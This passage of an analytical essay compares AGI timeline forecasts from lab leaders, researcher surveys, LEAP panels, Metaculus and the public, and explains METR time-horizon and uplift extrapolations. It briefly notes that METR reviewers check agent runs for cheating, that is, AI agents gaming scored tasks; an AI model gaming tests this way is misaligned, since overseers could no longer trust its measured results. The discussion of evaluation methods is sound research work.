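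That is what we would expect if people formed the belief before they took the job. Amodei said that OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted scaling too, and that his group left because it didn't trust them to take the dangers seriously, so this wasn't quite a split between believers and doubters. But a company whose founders all shared one view of the future will probably attract others who share it. Agreement among its staff is therefore much weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers. The staff may still be right, and the people who bet on scaling in 2020 have done well.

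Selection for people who expect AGI soon is also weaker than it sounds. Hassabis has wanted since childhood to build AI that could answer the deepest questions in science, and spent 15 years running a lab to do it, but his dates aren't the shortest. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks transformers, the design behind today's language models, are a dead end (Hassabis says he is clearly wrong). Anthropic hired Karpathy in May 2026 with his ten-year estimate still on record. To measure the selection effect properly, someone would have to ask new recruits for their dates when they join, ask again a year later, and compare their answers with those of similar people who turned the job down.

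The last explanation is that insiders may be generalizing from their own work. Most of them write software, and Amodei named coding as one of the areas where AI was progressing fastest. He said AI would take over the "little islands" of programming that still needed a person, and that the same would eventually happen in every industry. To somebody like Cherny, whose own job had changed beyond recognition in a few months, that must feel like a description of what is already happening. Someone with that experience could easily underestimate how different other jobs are.

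If so, insiders should be nearly right about software and too early about other things, and those who work in other fields should give later dates. The 90% prediction fits well, since it was off by a few months at Anthropic, by much more for the industry as a whole, and by even more for jobs that involve no code. Hassabis fits too, because his main interests are physics and biology, where running a program isn't enough to check a model's answer.

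Yet progress in biology seems to be one reason he now expects AGI sooner. 澎湃新闻 reports that his October forecast rests partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs. In February 2026 Isomorphic reported that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier DeepMind model, at predicting how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together in the hardest cases. As of October, it had not yet given any of its drugs to a patient, and it planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year.

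## What do AI researchers, forecasters and the public expect?

Most AI researchers don't work for the companies whose leaders' forecasts make the news. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed the wider field four times since 2016 by writing to people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its best-known result, from autumn 2023, is an even chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, twelve years later than Karpathy's 2035. But researchers in the same survey answered a very similar question with 2116, so neither date is very informative unless one knows how the team arrived at it.

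### Four surveys of published researchers

The first survey went to everyone who had published at either of two machine-learning conferences in 2015. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 of the 1,634 researchers replied. They were asked when there would be high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put the date at 2059, based on answers from 738 researchers. Small changes to the team's code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060.

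*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the next survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023, after ChatGPT came out. The date had moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. The team invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but that doesn't seem to explain the change.

Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers' forecasts moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Researchers had already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so those forecasts had less room to move earlier. Still, the contrast suggests that researchers answered the general question partly by mood, and that human-level AI felt closer after ChatGPT even to people who had hardly changed their minds about specific tasks.

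Researchers' forecasts for specific tasks don't always fit their general forecast, either. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Yet they expected machines to be able to do everything by 2047.

Researchers answered the fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026. AI Impacts summed them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Mathematics was an exception, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The median date for solving a Millennium-type problem was about 2054, slightly later than in the previous survey. OpenAI announced its solution to one such problem, Navier-Stokes, the same month the results appeared. The survey is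 a poor guide to what researchers think now, because their answers were 21 months old when published and came a full year before Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents.

The standard figure remained 2047 for most of 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review written early in the year, gave it as the result of the latest large survey of experts.

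The 2047 estimate may not represent the whole field. In 2023, 15% of the people the team contacted took part, which is within the usual range for a survey of that size. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have leaned towards alarmists. That article was about the researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction, but the dates could also be skewed if people who expect powerful AI soon are keener to answer questions about it. The field as a whole would then expect high-level machine intelligence even later than 2047. The mix of respondents certainly matters, since those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

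### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The 2047 date comes from the 1,714 people who were asked about tasks. Grace and her colleagues asked another 774 about occupations. They defined an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked when this would be true of every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

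This is strange, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every part of a surgeon's job better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what would be left for the surgeon. The date for occupations ought to be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. Yet every time, researchers have put it more than sixty years later. In 2016 they expected full automation of occupations in 2138, and in 2022 they expected it in 2164.

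Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they offer several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers who feared a war or a collapse could have allowed for it when they dated occupations.
- Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give one each for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that they thought would be among the last to go.
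- Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have answered when employers would actually replace their staff, although the question told them to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

Fear of disruption seems too weak to explain most of the gap, since people would have to expect it to delay science for decades. The warm-up questions are a more plausible explanation. Respondents who had just considered surgery, and then which job would be hardest to automate, would have difficulties in mind when they reached the main question, whereas those asked about tasks were not prompted to think of any.

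The jobs they named as hardest fit this explanation. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56, so AI researchers often chose work like their own. People at the labs, by contrast, expect programming to be automated early. But most people know the awkward parts of their own job better than those of other jobs, and Karpathy's example of the radiologists shows how much those parts can matter.

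Newspapers mostly reported the date for automating all tasks, though there is no good reason to prefer it to the date for automating all occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions and recommends giving a range instead of a single year. On that analysis, researchers see a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, which is about the year newspapers gave for a 50% chance, and an 80% chance by 2103.

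### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also asks the question in two ways. Half the respondents see three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and say in how many years the milestone will be that likely to have happened. The other half see three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and say how likely the milestone is by each.

Either way, a respondent supplies three points. The team fits a smooth curve to them (a gamma distribution), which gives that person's probability of arrival within any number of years *t*. It then averages the curves of all *n* respondents:

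F(*t*) = [F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)] / *n*

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It describes the group as a whole, and perhaps few of its members would give the same date.

In 2023, the researchers asked to name years gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2040, 17 years away. Those asked to name probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. The team weights the two halves equally to get its estimate of 2047. It found the same effect in its earlier surveys and doesn't know which form of the question produces better forecasts.

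Suppose a researcher is asked for the probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years and answers 10%, 30% and 70%. These numbers look cautious and reasonable, but they imply that the chance reaches 50% in about 35 years. If the same researcher were asked when the chance would reach 50%, "20 years" might come to mind first, and nothing in the question would suggest a date as distant as 50 years.

Karpathy also named a number of years, so he is best compared with the researchers who answered in the same form. They said 2040, which makes him about five years more bullish than they were, rather than twelve. The definitions are also fairly similar. "Every task" includes physical work, as does Karpathy's "any economically valuable task", though AI Impacts also requires the machines to be cheaper than people.

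### The panel that says 2050

LEAP, the panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Because it surveys the same people repeatedly, it can show whether individuals have changed their minds, which AI Impacts' surveys can't easily do. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

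Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI existed by the panel's definition. They also gave the year in which they expected this, if it happened at all. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the probability at 80%. For the year, the median expert gave 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065, and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

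The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. Multiplying the two answers accounts for this, making the chance of AGI by 2039 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. For an overall chance of 50%, the second answer has to reach 62.5%, which happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065. The experts' overall 50% date is therefore around 2057. This is approximate because the two medians may come from different people, but the adjustment clearly moves the experts' date later, and it moves the superforecasters' date later too.

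By this estimate, the typical expert on the panel gives AGI less than a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, and so would consider Karpathy's date quite possible but unlikely. Differing definitions of AGI don't explain the gap in any simple way, because LEAP's AGI doesn't need a robot, which should make it arrive sooner than Karpathy's, but it does have to be better than a very good professional at every office job.

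In the same wave, the experts expected that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. They expected it to take another twenty years before AI could do every kind of office work. They evidently think most of the difficulty lies in going from a day's programming to everything else, or in making the result reliable and cheap enough.

People who expect AI to speed up AI research would allow much less time for that step. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Both groups accepted that AI might come to improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth. That could explain much of the gap between the lab insiders and the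 surveys, since the surveys draw on a field that includes many academics.

The superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts, which is a little surprising. They also did so for the eight-hour software tasks, for which they gave 2028. Superforecasters earned the name by predicting mostly geopolitical events, where things usually change less than people expect, and Todd found that they had underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts had. They may be correcting for that underestimate. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

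### Metaculus

Anyone can submit a forecast on Metaculus. When Karpathy estimated that AGI was ten years away, the Metaculus forecast for the stricter of the site's two AGI questions was about two years earlier than his.

Different criteria must be part of the reason the Metaculus forecasts are so much earlier than LEAP's. A system that passed four particular tests would satisfy Metaculus but could still be far from meeting LEAP's conditions on breadth and price.

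LEAP and Metaculus also differ in who makes the forecasts. LEAP's organisers select experts, whereas Metaculus users decide for themselves which questions to answer, so those who forecast the date of AGI probably take the idea more seriously than the average economist does. That doesn't make them wrong, and other methods agree with them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found that both prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power had their central estimates in the 2030s. Karpathy's forecast of 2035 was ordinary among these estimates.

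### What the public expects

Surveys seldom ask the public when AGI will arrive, perhaps because the term would need explaining. They ask what AI will be able to do by a certain year. In *The AI expectations gap*, published by Anthropic in October, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic's staff the same questions. Among the adults, 39% expected that AI would be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff, so short timelines at Anthropic are not limited to its chief executive.

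The gap is far wider when people think about their own jobs. Only 5% of American workers expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with more than half of Anthropic's staff. Both groups may be right about themselves, since much of the work at an AI company is programming.

The public's two answers somewhat resemble the AI researchers' two dates. A large minority of Americans can imagine a machine doing brilliant science within four years, but hardly any can imagine it doing their own job. This may be because a scientific discovery is a single achievement and few people know what goes into it, whereas everyone knows what their own job involves.

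LEAP's members of the public also expected slower progress than its experts did. They expected AI to manage the eight-hour software tasks in 2037, seven years after the experts' date and nine after the superforecasters'. The panel rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. The experts' average was 8.06 and the public's was 7.25. The public's average had risen by only 0.07 since the previous summer, although AI had improved a great deal in those nine months.

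### Doubt, disappointment and dislike

People use "sceptical" for those who doubt that AGI is near, those who doubt that AI is much use now, and those who simply dislike it. A person can easily hold one of these views without the others, so none of this makes the public sceptical in any single sense.

Most of LEAP's experts expect AGI after 2040, but 57.5% expect AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. However, about two-thirds of both groups think AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

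In October 2025, Karpathy was disappointed with what AI could do and said that agents didn't work, yet he expected AGI much sooner than the experts did. Ordinary users also have some grounds for disappointment, since the time they save may seem small compared with the revolution they hear about. When Sacher and colleagues asked how much time AI saves on tasks that suit it, 26% of American adults who use AI at work said such a task takes a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

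Many people dislike AI even though they think it works well. In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov. As The Decoder reported, 64% worried that AI would cost people jobs, while 48% named cures for diseases such as cancer among their greatest hopes for it. According to oracore.dev's *Anthropic’s survey turns AI anxiety into policy*, 75% thought AI was at least as good as people at research. Even where respondents rated AI highly, nearly half wanted none of it in their own work.

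Pew's surveys show a similar mixture. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, draws partly on an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults. It found that AI experts were far more positive about AI than the public, including about jobs, though both groups wanted more control over how AI affects their lives and feared that the government would regulate it too little. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin that people will happily use AI for everyday chores but still worry about what it is doing to society.

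Dislike of AI may even grow as people expect more from it. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also predicted higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among American workers and Anthropic's staff. People may therefore be hostile to AI because they think AGI is close, so a poll that shows growing hostility is no evidence that they think it is far away.

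### Where ten years falls

The table below lists the estimates by date, starting with those of the full-time forecasters at the AI Futures Project. The exception is the public's estimate, which comes last because it is for a much easier milestone. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. The estimates are for different milestones and were made at different times, and people who answered in 2023 had seen only the first year of ChatGPT. Even so, Karpathy's estimate clearly falls between those of people who forecast AI by choice and those of the broader expert panels.

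| Group | When they answered | Milestone | Even odds by | Compared with 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time AI forecasters | November 2026 | AI researchers that outdo the best human ones | 2027 | 8 years earlier |
| Metaculus users | October 2025 | One system that passes four tests, including building a model car | October 2033 | About 2 years earlier |
| **Karpathy** | October 2025 | Any economically valuable task | About 2035, with no odds given | |
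| Published researchers who named a year | Autumn 2023 | Every task, more cheaply than people | 2040 | 5 years later |
| Published researchers, both forms of question | Autumn 2023 | Every task, more cheaply than people | 2047 | 12 years later |
| LEAP's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | All non-physical occupations, at a limited price | 2047, if it happens this century | At least 12 years later |
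| LEAP's experts | Spring 2026 | All non-physical occupations, at a limited price | 2050, if it happens this century; otherwise about 2057 | 15 to 22 years later |
| Published researchers asked about jobs | Autumn 2023 | Every occupation, more cheaply than people | 2116 | 81 years later |
| LEAP's members of the public | Spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks, with 80% success | 2037 | 2 years later, for a far easier milestone |

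## How do forecasters turn a trend into a date?

Karpathy named his date by feel, and most survey respondents probably did the same. The full-time forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculate theirs, then adjust the answer by judgement. They pick a quantity that keeps doubling, decide how large it has to be when AI reaches the milestone, and work out when the trend will get there:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(level required ÷ present level)

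The log₂ term is the number of doublings needed. Eightfold growth takes three doublings, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so at six months per doubling the wait is 18 months.

These models are based on one that Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, largely by comparison with the human brain. She then projected when a developer could afford that much, as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. Estimating the computation required was the hard part. Her estimates spanned many factors of ten, and each extra factor of a thousand takes about ten more doublings of affordable computation to reach, so the possible dates covered decades.

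The AI Futures Project's model still tracks "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. But it sets how much is required using evidence of what AI can already do. Until August 2026, that evidence was METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four,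 the geometric mean is two hours.) An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

Agents usually complete the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits a smooth, falling curve to the results. One way to write it is

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where p(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)^*b* has to equal 1/4. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, but if *b* is 1/2, it is only a sixteenth. An erratic AI that fails some short tasks and completes some long ones has a low *b*, and therefore a very short 80% horizon.

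Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend to get the doubling time. It also tried straight-line and hyperbolic growth, but both fit the data up to March 2025 much worse.

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. That refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. GPT-5 wouldn't necessarily be able to replace an employee for two hours, because METR's contractors are new to each task, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

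### From seven months to 3.6

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the original finding that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR offered the four-month figure only as a possibility, though some later news reports treat it as the original finding. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the current doubling time was 4 months, and his colleague Lifland's was 4.5.

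METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at seven months per doubling.

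Some of the earlier acceleration may have come from the tasks used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of 59 minutes, so leading models probably passed through this easier range around 2024. The easier range can't explain the fast growth since then, because Fithian finds that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises by a fairly steady amount each time the human completion time doubles.

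The acceleration may also be limited to certain subjects. The research organisation Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

### Seven doublings to a working year

Suppose AI needs a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, to reach some milestone. The best models had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings. That would take 25 months, until April 2028, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 49 months, until April 2030, if it doubles every seven months.

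Requiring 80% success would make both dates later. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it needs two more doublings to reach the same length, which takes seven months at the faster pace and fourteen at the slower one.

The starting point is also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's February 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings.

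| Starting horizon | 2,000 hours at 3.6 months per doubling | 2,000 hours at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 66 hours in February 2026 | Summer 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 16 hours in March 2026 | April 2028 | April 2030 |
| 5.3 hours in February 2026 | Late summer 2028 | Early 2031 |

The interval is wide because METR had few long tasks and Opus 4.6 could do most of them. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. With so few failures, it is hard to tell at what task length its success rate drops to half. The human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks that January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. It has since warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable.

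The shortage of tasks already existed in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models moved from a horizon of about one hour to about four that year, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. It argues that 14 tasks are far too few to support any conclusion about AGI timelines.

That seems fair about individual scores but too harsh on the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler redid METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. A large systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but none of the variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%. In the worked example, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster pace. An error in the present level shifts the date by a fixed amount like this, while an error in the doubling time changes the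 whole wait proportionally. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that many 2,000-hour tasks are really single tasks. Several people can't usefully work together on debugging one failed test, but they can divide a month-long project, and they nearly always divide one that takes years. She compares such projects to a test of 100 sums, which is 100 tasks of 30 seconds each rather than one long task. If big projects break up in the same way, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could manage projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others doing the pieces. The horizon would then shoot up instead of doubling at a steady rate. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing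 six months' work cleanly enough might itself take two months.

Nobody knows what horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he assumes, this change makes the date about six months earlier.

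### Work that is hard to mark

In its November update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgement and has slow or unclear feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

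The models are improving at this work. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for those of a year ago. But two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

Forecasters can use a trend in checkable tasks to date only some milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher differs from an Automated Coder largely in its skill at choosing research directions, and it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. A forecaster who extends the trend to cover that skill is assuming that the skill will improve at a similar rate.

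### Extrapolating the speed-up instead

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted a measure that is closer to the milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. If *U*₀ is the present uplift and *D* is the doubling time, then after *t* months

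*U*(*t*) − 1 = (*U*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*D*)

Setting *U*(*t*) equal to *U*\*, the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *D* × log₂((*U*\* − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. The doubling applies to the amount above 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. Four doublings take 20 months and raise the uplift to 3x, 5x, 9x and then 17x. It reaches 20x about a month later, which is May 2028 if we count from August 2026.

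| Inputs | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Required uplift of 10x | 16 | December 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x and doubling time of 10 months | 66 | Early 2032 |

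Estimates of present uplift vary widely. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated 4x on average. This was probably too high, since people find it hard to judge how long a job would have taken without help. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all the labour in AI research, of which coding is only a part.

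Lifland and colleagues estimate the doubling time from the same Anthropic surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The amount above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. They lengthen this to 3.5 months because the later survey came when Anthropic had an unusually strong new model, Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo lengthens it to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who think progress is slower. If staff exaggerated equally in both surveys, that wouldn't slow the measured growth, but growing enthusiasm could make uplift appear to rise faster than it did.

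More recent evidence comes from METR's experiment in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

That compares a new AI with an older one, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with having no AI, but it does give a minimum for how fast the uplift grew. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 2x on this task, Fable 5 gave 3.6x, and the amount above 1 rose from 1 to 2.6. Whatever uplift above 1x one assumes for Opus 4.6, that amount grew by a factor of more than 1.8. The two models came out about four months apart, so the doubling time on this task was under five months. This was a pilot with a single, easily measured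 task, but the result fits Kokotajlo's input better than it fits a doubling time of ten months.

The required uplift has the least direct evidence of any input, because no company has an Automated Coder to measure. The project's full model gives 32x in its median case. The authors lower this to 20x because the model leaves out the possibility of using AI to do coding less efficiently than people would. The forecast uses the logarithm of the uplift, so raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months.

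### Why three colleagues give different dates

The authors combine the simple formula with two other methods, based on time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and each author decides how much weight to give the three. The table shows their overall forecasts from August for an Automated Coder, if companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The last column shows the doubling time that would produce each median in the simple formula, using Kokotajlo's other two inputs.

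| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Doubling time that gives the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3.5 months |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 7 months |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 10 months |

Kokotajlo's overall median is six months earlier than the date the simple formula gives. One likely reason is that the formula keeps the doubling time constant, while the authors expect growth in uplift to speed up somewhat.

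The medians seem to differ mainly because forecasters assume different rates of growth. Lifland is one of the colleagues whose longer estimates of the doubling time persuaded Kokotajlo to raise his own, and no plausible change to the required uplift would put their medians two years apart. The authors also say that people disagree strongly about how far the time-horizon trend will curve upwards, which can produce vastly different predictions.

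The late dates must reflect a different doubt. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a date of October 2070 would require uplift to double about every ten years, far slower than the present trend, so Lifland must be leaving room for the trend to stall. Kokotajlo leaves far less room for that, although their 10% dates are only five months apart.

All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised and encouraged the authors. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would provide, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. In November, all three forecasts moved earlier.

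With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the doubling time would have to be 26 months for an Automated Coder to arrive as late as October 2035. Someone who accepts the trend can still agree with Karpathy's date for AGI, but only if they expect a long delay between automating programming and automating everything else.

### Naam's objection from real work

Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have been extrapolating the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (21 November 2026), he compares benchmark trends with figures on how well AI does the work people give it inside OpenAI and Google. To estimate benchmark horizons, he converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, into METR's units. At 80% success, the resulting horizons are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

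He also gives much larger ratios of 133 and 177, which use a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of 1 September. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare matching models. The 26.7-hour figure also looks too high. METR's update suggests that the best models' 50% horizon is about a working week. If their 80% horizon is a quarter of that, it would be about ten hours.

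In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 18 November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledged there that its models do less well on the real tasks its employees assign than on the tasks in METR's original set.

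Some of the November figures come from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Google's nine-minute horizon is based on Naam's reading of what the company published about its Gemini 4 Argon model.

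An intern with a horizon of 12 minutes can still do some tasks that take days. Suppose that an agent succeeds half the time on three-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks. METR's type of curve fits those two points with a *b* of about 0.5, and it gives a success rate of roughly one in four on tasks that take three working days. OpenAI claimed that its system could do such tasks but gave no success rate. An employer who wants to leave the work unsupervised will care more about the 80% horizon of 12 minutes.

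The best reply to Naam starts from how sensitive an 80% horizon is to impossible tasks. Some of the work that employees give an agent is impossible, perhaps because the instructions are unclear or the agent lacks access to a file. METR designs its tasks to avoid this. Suppose 15% of real tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a *b* of 1, this cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, though the agent is no less capable. If 19% are impossible, it cuts the horizon to a twentieth, and above 20% there is no 80% horizon. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has had to answer.

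The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15% of tasks were impossible, it would shorten by less than a third. But the best models' 50% horizon on METR's tasks is still about 40 hours, ten to twenty times as long as the two-to-four-hour research tasks on which OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time. So Naam is right that a benchmark horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in an ordinary working day. METR has long warned about this, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several factors of ten.

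The effect on the forecast date depends on whether the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months each. In the earlier example, it would move the 2,000-hour date from April 2028 to about October 2029, still well before 2035. The delay could be far longer if horizons are growing much more slowly in real work than on benchmarks. Naam says they are, and points out that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much less between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

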